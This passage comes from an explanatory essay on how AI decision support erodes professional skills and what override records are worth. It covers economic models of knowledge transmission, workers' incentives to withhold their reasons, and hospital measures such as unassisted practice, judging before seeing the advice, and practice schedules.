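Cai proposes taxing AI use, with the highest rate for novices, or requiring junior staff to do a minimum amount of work themselves, as medical residents already do. The companion paper shows that the right tax also depends on who sells the AI. In a competitive market, the price is too low because it doesn't include the damage to future data. A monopolist has a reason to protect the data but also charges a high markup. In the paper's calculations, the monopolist restricts use so much that a subsidy would be better than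 a tax.

### Beginners' work

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) studies what happens when experts no longer need novices. In its model, novices do routine work for experts and learn by watching them. A junior lawyer, for example, might review documents for a senior colleague and see how she handles a negotiation. If a machine does the routine work more cheaply, the expert saves money but the novice loses the chance to learn.

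The central equation is

k′ = (L + ν)^θ × k

where k is the stock of tacit knowledge in one generation and k′ the stock in the next. L is the amount of routine work that novices do, ν measures how much people discover for themselves, and θ determines how strongly both affect the next generation's knowledge. Suppose θ is 0.5, L is 1.34 and ν is 0.1. Knowledge then grows by 20% per generation. If machines take over half of the novices' work, it shrinks by about 12%.

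Novices would sometimes gain by paying experts to keep employing them. But most have little money and can't borrow against skills they haven't learned yet. They also can't tell beforehand which experts have the most to teach, so the best experts don't get the full value of their teaching. Ide shows that either problem is enough to cause too much automation. The result holds only if novices would have learned from the automated work. If software takes over only repetitive tasks that teach nothing, the next generation loses very little.

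In Ide's main illustration, automating 5% of entry-level tasks reduces annual growth in American output per person by 0.05 percentage points, and automating 30% reduces it by 0.35 points. Within 20 years, the larger reduction would cancel out a one-time productivity gain of 7%. These figures are very sensitive to θ. If θ is 0.28 instead of 0.5, the loss from automating 30% of tasks falls to about 0.1 points. Ide presents the calculation as an illustration, not a forecast, and leaves out any help AI might give in producing new ideas.

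Some evidence suggests that employers need fewer beginners. Ide cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found employment of early-career workers fell by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI. In an August 2026 update, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen estimated that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. Fewer jobs mean fewer opportunities to learn at work, but these figures don't measure how much the missing workers would have learnt.

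But AI can also give experts a reason to hire more novices, if it helps novices avoid mistakes and so need less supervision. A dosing schedule that lets the nurse practitioner start an SGLT2 inhibitor himself could have this effect, but software that ordered the drug without him would not.

Ide also considers AI that advises people once they are experts. It helps those who learnt too little as novices, but novices who expect this help have less reason to learn. That changes if the AI can explain its reasoning well enough for people to learn from it. Ide notes that AI companies may not want to provide such explanations, because customers who learn from the system will depend on it less.

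Ide suggests subsidies for mentoring, taxes on entry-level automation and incentives to develop AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. A mentoring subsidy seems the easiest to justify for a hospital, since it pays directly for teaching. A tax would require the government to decide which automated tasks used to teach people something. Ide's mechanism doesn't involve override records, and would operate even if the software never learnt from its users.

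### Why a worker might not explain an override

In the economic models, workers' recorded decisions are a by-product of their work. But a worker can choose how much to explain, and explaining may leave her worse off. Suppose a salesperson at a metals retailer raises a recommended price because she knows that a client always runs short of aluminium at the end of a quarter. If she gives this reason, the company can add it to the software. The next recommendation will be better, but she'll be easier to replace and have a weaker case for a pay rise.

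A worker who considers only her own interests will explain the override if

b + p > q × H

where b is what the improved tool is worth to her, p is any payment, q is the chance that explaining harms her career and H is the cost to her if it does. If b is 1, q is 20% and H is 10, she expects to lose 2 and gain 1, so she says nothing. If her explanation is worth 5 to the company, a payment between 1 and 5 would leave both better off. The difficulty is that the company can't judge what the explanation is worth until it has heard it, and then it no longer needs to pay.

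The risk a doctor takes by sharing her knowledge depends on what she knows. She loses nothing by recording that a patient has stopped taking his tablets, because the fact applies only to that patient. A general method that few colleagues know is more valuable to withhold. If many colleagues know it, withholding it protects her very little, since any of them can reveal it.

She also can't protect everything she knows by keeping quiet. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer built models of 17 salespeople from their past prices without asking them to explain anything. A salesperson could hide the patterns in her pricing only by setting worse prices, and she would lose sales. Withholding a reason works best when it depends on private information, which is also when a developer most needs the reason.

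People may distort their reasons for rejecting a recommendation. If supervisors can see the records, the nurse practitioner may choose "clinical judgement" instead of admitting that he isn't comfortable starting the drug. The developer could then mistake a training problem for a medical objection. If managers reward high adherence, he may accept the recommendation just to avoid giving a reason.

It is hard to tell how often staff withhold what they know. The alert studies found many vague and meaningless reasons, but haste and badly designed menus could explain those just as well. Many doctors also teach and publish what they know without being paid for each idea. A hospital could test for withholding by promising a randomly chosen group of staff that managers won't see their reasons, then comparing how specific and accurate those reasons are with those from other staff.

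### Pay, job guarantees and rights over the data

Companies already train models on records of their employees' work. The customer-service assistant that Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied was trained this way, and it helped the least experienced agents most and the best agents hardly at all. The agents with the most to teach the system therefore gained little from using it. GitHub instead trained one of its models on recordings of volunteers' editing sessions. Volunteers can refuse to take part, but they may differ from the people who will use the product.

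Paying for each explanation would encourage long or invented ones. Paying for the improvement it produces would be fairer, but a single explanation rarely has a measurable effect and may prove useful only months later. It is simpler to pay staff for the time they spend explaining their decisions and to share part of any savings among the whole team. Sharing the savings also avoids singling out one person for writing down what everybody knew.

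A job guarantee reduces q, the chance that explaining harms the worker. The salesperson would explain without payment if the guarantee reduced that chance from 20% to below 10%. However, the guarantee doesn't protect her bargaining power, because the company could keep her and still refuse to raise her pay. A one-year guarantee is also worth little if the software will use her knowledge for ten years.

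Rights over the data could limit who benefits from it. A salesperson may be willing to improve her own employer's tool but not one that the developer also sells to competitors that might otherwise hire her. A contract could restrict such sharing, forbid using override reasons in performance reviews, or give staff a share of the revenue. But in the example of the five hospitals, restricting sharing would eliminate the benefit of 80 to the other four. A right to delete records is less useful once a developer has trained a model on them, because removing one person's influence may require retraining. One person's records are seldom worth much alone, so staff would probably get better terms by negotiating together.

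The law gives workers some protection but doesn't settle who should be paid. Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has required employers to have a legal basis for using data that identifies employees, to tell them what it will be used for, and to collect only what that purpose requires. Consent is often a poor legal basis because employees may not feel free to refuse. They can ask for a copy of their data, but the regulation doesn't entitle them to a share of the earnings from a model trained on it. In Germany, works councils also have a say over technical systems that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. American workers depend more on state law and on their contracts and unions.

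### When it makes sense to let a skill lapse

Paying to preserve a skill makes sense only if the skill is still useful. Cai acknowledges that earlier automation made some skills obsolete without obvious harm to society. Ide writes that if AI keeps improving faster than people can pass on their knowledge, AI becomes the better source of growth.

Suppose a model is wrong in 10 of every 1,000 cases. Well-practised doctors correct six of these errors but also override 12 correct recommendations. If every mistake does equal harm, accepting every recommendation would be better for patients, because it would lead to 10 bad decisions instead of 16. The hospital could also save the 100 it spends on practice. The other four hospitals might benefit too, since the developer would no longer be training the model on mostly mistaken corrections. The bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which most judges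 did worse than the algorithm, suggests that such cases exist.

A skill can be worth keeping as insurance even if it doesn't improve everyday decisions. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that the model fails badly, for instance because a new drug makes its recommendations unsafe. If skilled staff would prevent a loss of 3,000, their skill is worth 150 a year on average, more than the practice costs. If they would prevent a loss of only 1,000, their skill is worth 50 a year, less than the practice costs, and the hospital should find a cheaper precaution.

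The insurance is more valuable for skills that take a long time to rebuild. Ide cites MacKenzie and Spinardi's historical study of nuclear weapons, which suggests that losing a single generation of engineers can erase essential knowledge. Rebuilding that knowledge is then closer to reinventing it than to following old instructions. By contrast, a warehouse could probably retrain its packers quickly.

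In Ide's worst case, AI improves rapidly at first and then stalls. People stop learning because the system is better than they are, and by the time its progress slows, nobody can take over. A company that looks only at current accuracy could let this happen. But keeping every skill in case progress stalls would be very expensive. The planner in Cai's model leaves some low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI because they would rebuild their skills too slowly to make retraining worthwhile. An organisation can likewise let most of its staff lose a skill and pay a smaller group to keep it.

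### Deciding for a particular task

The hospital should first compare the model alone, skilled doctors alone, and skilled doctors using the model on the same recent cases. The comparison needs a standard of correctness independent of both the model and the doctors being tested. Some cases should involve recent changes, such as a new drug or a different group of patients, because a model trained on old records is most likely to fail on them. If the doctors improve on the model only for certain patients, the hospital can concentrate on the skills needed for those patients.

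The developer can estimate how much one hospital's corrections are worth to others by training two versions of the model, one on override records from hospitals that pay for unassisted practice and the other on an equal number from hospitals that don't. It would then test both at hospitals whose records it hadn't used. If they perform equally well, the practice has no measurable benefit for other hospitals, and each hospital can decide for itself whether to pay for it. Ideally, hospitals would be randomly assigned to provide the practice, since those that choose to pay for it may have better doctors to begin with.

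The hospital also needs to know what its staff do with the time they save. Kallel and El Louadi consider this a central test of whether AI erodes shared knowledge. If doctors use the time to study difficult cases, losing a routine skill may be worthwhile. But some routine skills support others. A doctor who no longer chooses common drugs may become slower to recognise their side effects, and a test of prescribing alone would miss that.

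A company choosing boxes could settle most of these questions within weeks, because it sees the results immediately. A hospital treating heart failure may have to decide before it has good evidence, because treatments change and some outcomes take months or years to appear. The hospital would then be prudent to keep some doctors in practice and repeat the comparison after major updates, because it can cancel a training programme much faster than it can replace the people who knew how to teach it.

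## Keeping people able to overrule the system

A hospital that wants its doctors to keep their skills can have them do some of their work without the software. It can also change when and how the software gives advice, or teach staff where that advice is likely to be wrong.

| Measure | How it could help | Accuracy today | Unassisted skill later | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular work without the software | Staff practise the whole task | May fall in those cases | Plausible, but only anecdotes support it | Slower work |
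| Judging before seeing the advice | Staff have to form a view of their own | Good results in experiments | Signs of learning within one session | Extra time on every case |
| Help that adapts to the user | The software sometimes holds back the answer | Better in two experiments | Not yet established | Development and testing |
| Training on what the model can't know | Staff learn which facts to look for | Unknown | Novices disagree with the AI much as experienced staff do | Preparing and updating cases |
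| Showing colleagues' reasons | Staff see where the software tends to fail | Staff say they question it more | Staff say it sharpens their skills | Writing reasons and protecting privacy |

All five measures address reliance on AI in general, and a hospital could use them even if nobody retrained the software on overrides. The last two can also use override records.

### Regular work without the software

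*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that some cancer specialists had started practising without AI on their own initiative. The researchers followed the first year of a system that plans radiation treatment at a five-site North American hospital group. The 42 participants were radiation oncologists, physicists, administrators and dosimetrists, who draw up the treatment plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff explained their thinking as they worked.

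Planning became 15% faster. But a dosimetrist who used to make three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped after one or two, and by the ninth month at least three dosimetrists said they had become worse at planning manually. In one workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the AI, and they took longer than they used to. This was an informal exercise with very few people, so it is much weaker evidence than the colonoscopy studies.

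One participant made at least one plan a week without the AI. Another spent a weekly session outlining tumours and organs by hand, and officially recorded it as quality assurance. They said this kept their skills sharp, but the study doesn't report testing whether it did.

When a physicist argued for time to practise, an administrator replied that this would be hard to sell when the software made everyone 15% faster. Practice would use up little of that gain. Suppose a plan takes 100 minutes by hand and 85 with the software. If staff make 5% of their plans by hand, the average rises from 85 minutes to 85.75, so the hospital keeps 95% of the time it saved. It would keep somewhat less if staff had already become slower at working by hand.

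### Judging before seeing the advice

A physicist at the same hospital group started a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the software's plan before running it, and the closest guess won a coffee. The game makes people think before they see the answer, but it rewards them for matching the software's plan, which may not be the best one.

Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested a more formal version with 1,096 people recruited online. Each participant first estimated, without advice, how likely each of 50 real defendants was to break the terms of their release. Participants who were then shown an algorithm's estimate could revise their own. One group always saw the algorithm's estimate, a second never did, a third saw it only when another model predicted that it would improve their answer, and a fourth saw it for randomly chosen defendants.

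The researchers scored each final estimate as

1 − (y − ŷ)²

where ŷ is the estimated risk and y is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 if he didn't. An estimate of 30% for someone who kept to the terms therefore scores 0.91. The algorithm alone scored about 0.80.

| When participants saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | First estimates at least as accurate as the algorithm's |
|---|---|---|
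| Never | 0.719 | 52.5% |
| For randomly chosen defendants | 0.755 | 56.8% |
| Always | 0.770 | 58.0% |
| When the second model expected it to help | 0.781 | 62.5% |

The scores measure people's current accuracy, which the advice improved. Because everyone judged before seeing the advice, the scores can't show whether judging first helps. An earlier experiment that Noti and Chen describe provides better evidence that it does, because people predicted most accurately when they judged first and then saw the advice. Judging first didn't fully protect them, though. Their first estimates were better than the algorithm's in 36% of cases, and they made about a third of those estimates worse after seeing the advice.

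The last column is closer to a measure of skill, because participants made these estimates before seeing any advice on that defendant. Those who had received advice on earlier defendants did better, which suggests that they learnt from it. But they may partly have learnt to imitate the algorithm, since an estimate that matches the algorithm's counts as at least as accurate. The advice was also still available for other cases, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would remember a month later.

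Effort may explain some of the difference between the groups. Participants who always saw the advice could treat their first estimate as a draft. In the group with selective advice, the first estimate was final 63% of the time, so participants had more reason to take it seriously.

Selective advice had two drawbacks. Participants who received it wrongly classed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms as low-risk, compared with 42% for participants who always saw advice. They also accepted 74% of the advice they saw, compared with 31%. Participants who saw advice at random accepted 68%, so people may take advice more seriously just because they get it less often. That helps only if the advice is good, so an organisation that withholds much of its advice should check that its staff haven't become more willing to accept wrong recommendations.

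### Help that adapts to the user

The computer scientists Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos developed software that can vary what kind of help it gives and when. According to Harvard's engineering school, 316 participants in one online experiment and 964 in another chose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. They first took a test of their skill at the task and answered questions about how much they enjoyed analytical thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition.

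*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes software that chooses, for each patient, whether to show the decision-maker a full recommendation, give a partial explanation or withhold the answer. It bases the choice on the decision-maker's estimated skill, their need for cognition and the AI's confidence in its own answer. The researchers trained the software by reinforcement learning, in which software learns which actions earn the most reward. They could reward either correct immediate decisions or learning, measured by how accurate people are on later tasks without AI.

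Getting decisions right today can conflict with helping people improve. Suppose someone gets 60% of cases right alone and 85% with a recommendation. Withholding one recommendation means she makes 0.25 fewer correct decisions on average. If the practice makes her half a percentage point more accurate over the next 100 cases she decides alone, she gains 0.5 correct decisions, so the practice is worthwhile. If she will decide only 20 more cases alone, she gains 0.1 and should get the recommendation. Software designed only to maximize accuracy today would give it to her every time, and might help the least skilled people so often that they never improve.

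In both experiments, people whose help was optimised for accuracy made significantly better decisions than people who always got a recommendation with an explanation. In many cases, they also did better than either people or the AI alone. Harvard SEAS doesn't give the size of the improvement and reports no gain in later unassisted performance. The experiments therefore support adaptive help as a way to improve immediate decisions, but whether it can preserve a professional's skill is still an open question, especially since the participants made low-stakes choices about invented patients.

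### Training on what the model cannot know

Working without the software gives staff little practice at disagreeing with it. To disagree for good reasons, they need to know which facts the software lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-maltreatment hotline have used a risk-scoring tool since 2016 to help decide which reports to prioritise. *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports, from interviews and observations, that they had little or no opportunity to learn about the tool or how to work with it effectively.

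*Training Towards Critical Use* (2023) tested a remedy in a randomised online experiment on the same kind of screening. Participants practised making decisions with AI predictions at an accelerated pace, with no real child at risk. Novices came to disagree with the AI in patterns similar to those of experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they used the written account of each case, which the model did not have, to decide when to rely on its predictions.

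This is encouraging evidence that fairly cheap training can change how novices override the AI. However, novices who learn to disagree with the AI as experienced workers do may still be wrong, because experience doesn't guarantee good judgement, as the bail study by Angelova and colleagues showed. The researchers used experienced workers as the benchmark because such decisions often have no clear correct answer that matches both the AI's prediction and the worker's goals. It would also be useful to test the novices again months later to see whether they still drew on the written accounts.

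A clinic could build similar training from its override records. The most useful records would be those where the clinician had information the software lacked, such as that a patient had stopped taking his tablets. A trainee would see the data the software had, decide what else to ask, and then learn what the clinician had found out. The clinic would have to update this training whenever the software changed. If developers added a field for missed tablets, staff who had learnt to correct for them would count the same fact twice.

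### Showing colleagues' reasons

Staff can also learn such facts from each other during ordinary work. When the cancer specialists began to worry that they were approving plans too quickly, Ehsan and colleagues added a display to the planning software that showed, next to the AI's predictions, what the specialists' own colleagues had decided in similar earlier cases, when and why. One reason was that a patient from abroad had visa constraints, which affected the choice of treatment but were not in the AI's data.

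Participants said that seeing these reasons helped them judge when to trust the AI and made them less likely to follow it blindly. Some said watching colleagues handle complex cases had improved their own manual skills. Others realised from a colleague's override that they might have been approving plans too quickly.

These are self-reports from staff who had asked for help with the problem and worked with the researchers on the solution. The study didn't compare them with similar staff who lacked the display, so it can't show how much the display improved their decisions or their skill. A hospital could find out by giving the display to randomly chosen teams and later testing all the teams without the software.

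Sharing reasons can also make the override records less reliable. Suppose a respected oncologist rejects a plan and five colleagues follow her example in similar cases. A developer who counts six independent objections will overestimate the evidence against the plan. The hospital could reduce this problem by showing colleagues' reasons only after each clinician has recorded a first judgement. Clinicians could still change their minds, and the record would show the change.

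In the hospital group, only clinicians could see the records. Clinicians could hide their names, and the researchers kept the data separate from performance figures. Staff might otherwise have hesitated to admit uncertainty or criticise a colleague's decision.

### How performance targets undo these measures

A clinician who is rewarded for speed has an incentive to skip the unassisted case, enter a careless first judgement and leave the reason blank. According to an administrator in the same study, the hospital's board wanted a 20% increase in productivity while clinicians wanted quality. If managers fill all the time the software saves with extra cases, staff will have no time to practise.

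Adherence targets are more directly harmful. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and managers want staff to accept 95% of all recommendations. Staff can then override at most 50. Even a clinician whose training lets her spot every error must accept 50 wrong recommendations to meet the target, and the records will show those as agreement.

In July 2026, Business Insider reported on internal Amazon documents about software that decides where warehouse employees should work. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the report, Amazon's measures of success for 2026 included fewer manual staffing interventions by managers. One planning document listed enforcement as the final goal for the year. Amazon told Business Insider that the article's main premise was incorrect. El HuffPost's *Apágalo ahora y te lo explico*, a Spanish account, adds that the company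 described the software as a pilot in a few American warehouses, where managers still made the final staffing decisions.

The managers seem to have had both good and bad reasons for intervening. Some complained that the software moved people away after a brief dip in the number of parcels, or that it ignored differences in employees' physical abilities. Others wanted to keep more people in their own area, and the documents describe overstaffing and altered time records. Setting a target for fewer interventions would discourage the useful ones too.

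Amazon could compare the algorithm with its managers by enforcing only a random selection of recommendations, as in the car-parts trial. One of the documents argues that Amazon can't measure the algorithm's accuracy without enforcing its recommendations, but a random selection would be enough for this comparison.

Enforcement also gives managers less practice. BloombergQuint describes a similar policy from 2019, when Amazon executives told managers at one warehouse to rely on a staffing program that refreshed its recommendations every 15 minutes. Managers could step in if something went wrong but were generally not supposed to. A new manager there would have had few chances to learn how to staff a shift.

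An organisation can avoid these problems by leaving unassisted cases out of individual speed figures, treating practice as paid work and setting no targets for how often staff follow or override recommendations. To measure how well a team uses the software, managers can give the team test cases with known answers and count the wrong recommendations it rejects and the correct ones it accepts.

### A practice schedule

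If a unit divides 10,000 cases a year equally among 20 staff and has them handle 5% without AI assistance, that makes 500 unassisted cases, or 25 per person, about one every two weeks. The software should choose these cases at random from those that are safe to handle without it.

If each unassisted case takes ten minutes longer, the practice adds 83 hours a year to the unit's work, or just over four hours per person. A specialist who spent 15 minutes reviewing each decision would need another 125 hours. The review is worth the time, because staff learn little from practice if they never find out what they missed. The reviewed cases also help check the model, since its advice didn't influence the decisions.

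Nobody has established how many unassisted cases it takes to keep a skill, so one every two weeks is only a reasonable starting point. It is too few for rare problems. If a condition occurs in 2% of cases, each person will meet it unassisted about once every two years.

The schedule works better as a check on the unit than on any one person. The figures below use the same sample-size formula as for colonoscopies and assume that staff decide 80% of unassisted cases correctly.

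| | Whole unit | One person |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted cases a year | 500 | 25 |
| Margin of error for one year's result | ±3.5 percentage points | ±16 percentage points |
| Fall between two years that the unit could reliably detect | From 80% to about 72% | From 80% to about 44% |

The unit would notice a large general decline within a year, but a smaller one would take longer. An individual's result is mostly luck. Even if all 20 staff were equally good, there would be about a 60% chance that at least one of them got 16 or fewer of their 25 cases right. A manager could discuss the mistakes with that person but shouldn't conclude from the score that the person had lost skill.

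### When to use simulation instead

For many decisions, the unit can protect patients by hiding the recommendation only until the clinician has recorded her own decision. She then sees the recommendation and can reconsider before anyone acts. This suits radiation planning, where treatment can't be undone but staff can compare a manual plan with the software's before treatment begins.

Some help is useful only at the moment of the decision. A doctor who misses a growth during a colonoscopy can't easily go back for it after the patient has gone home. In randomised trials, AI increased the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma by an average of 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, if the AI were switched off for 500 colonoscopies, doctors would find adenomas in about 40 fewer patients. Many of those growths would never become dangerous, and the trials may exaggerate the benefit,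 but this is still a lot to give up so that doctors can practise without AI.

Withholding AI help from a real case is unacceptable when good evidence shows that the help prevents serious harm and the clinician couldn't see the AI's output in time to correct a mistake. It is also unacceptable when a newcomer can't yet do the task safely and has no supervisor present. In these situations, staff should practise on simulated or recorded cases instead. These can't replace every part of the job. For example, a doctor who watches a recorded colonoscopy practises spotting growths but not steering the camera.

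If a fifth of the unit's cases were too risky to leave unassisted, 5% of the remaining 8,000 would be 400 cases, or 20 per person. Each person could make up the other five with simulations of the risky cases, including some rare conditions. If everyone worked through the same five simulations, the unit could see which problems most of its staff missed and plan the next year's training around them.
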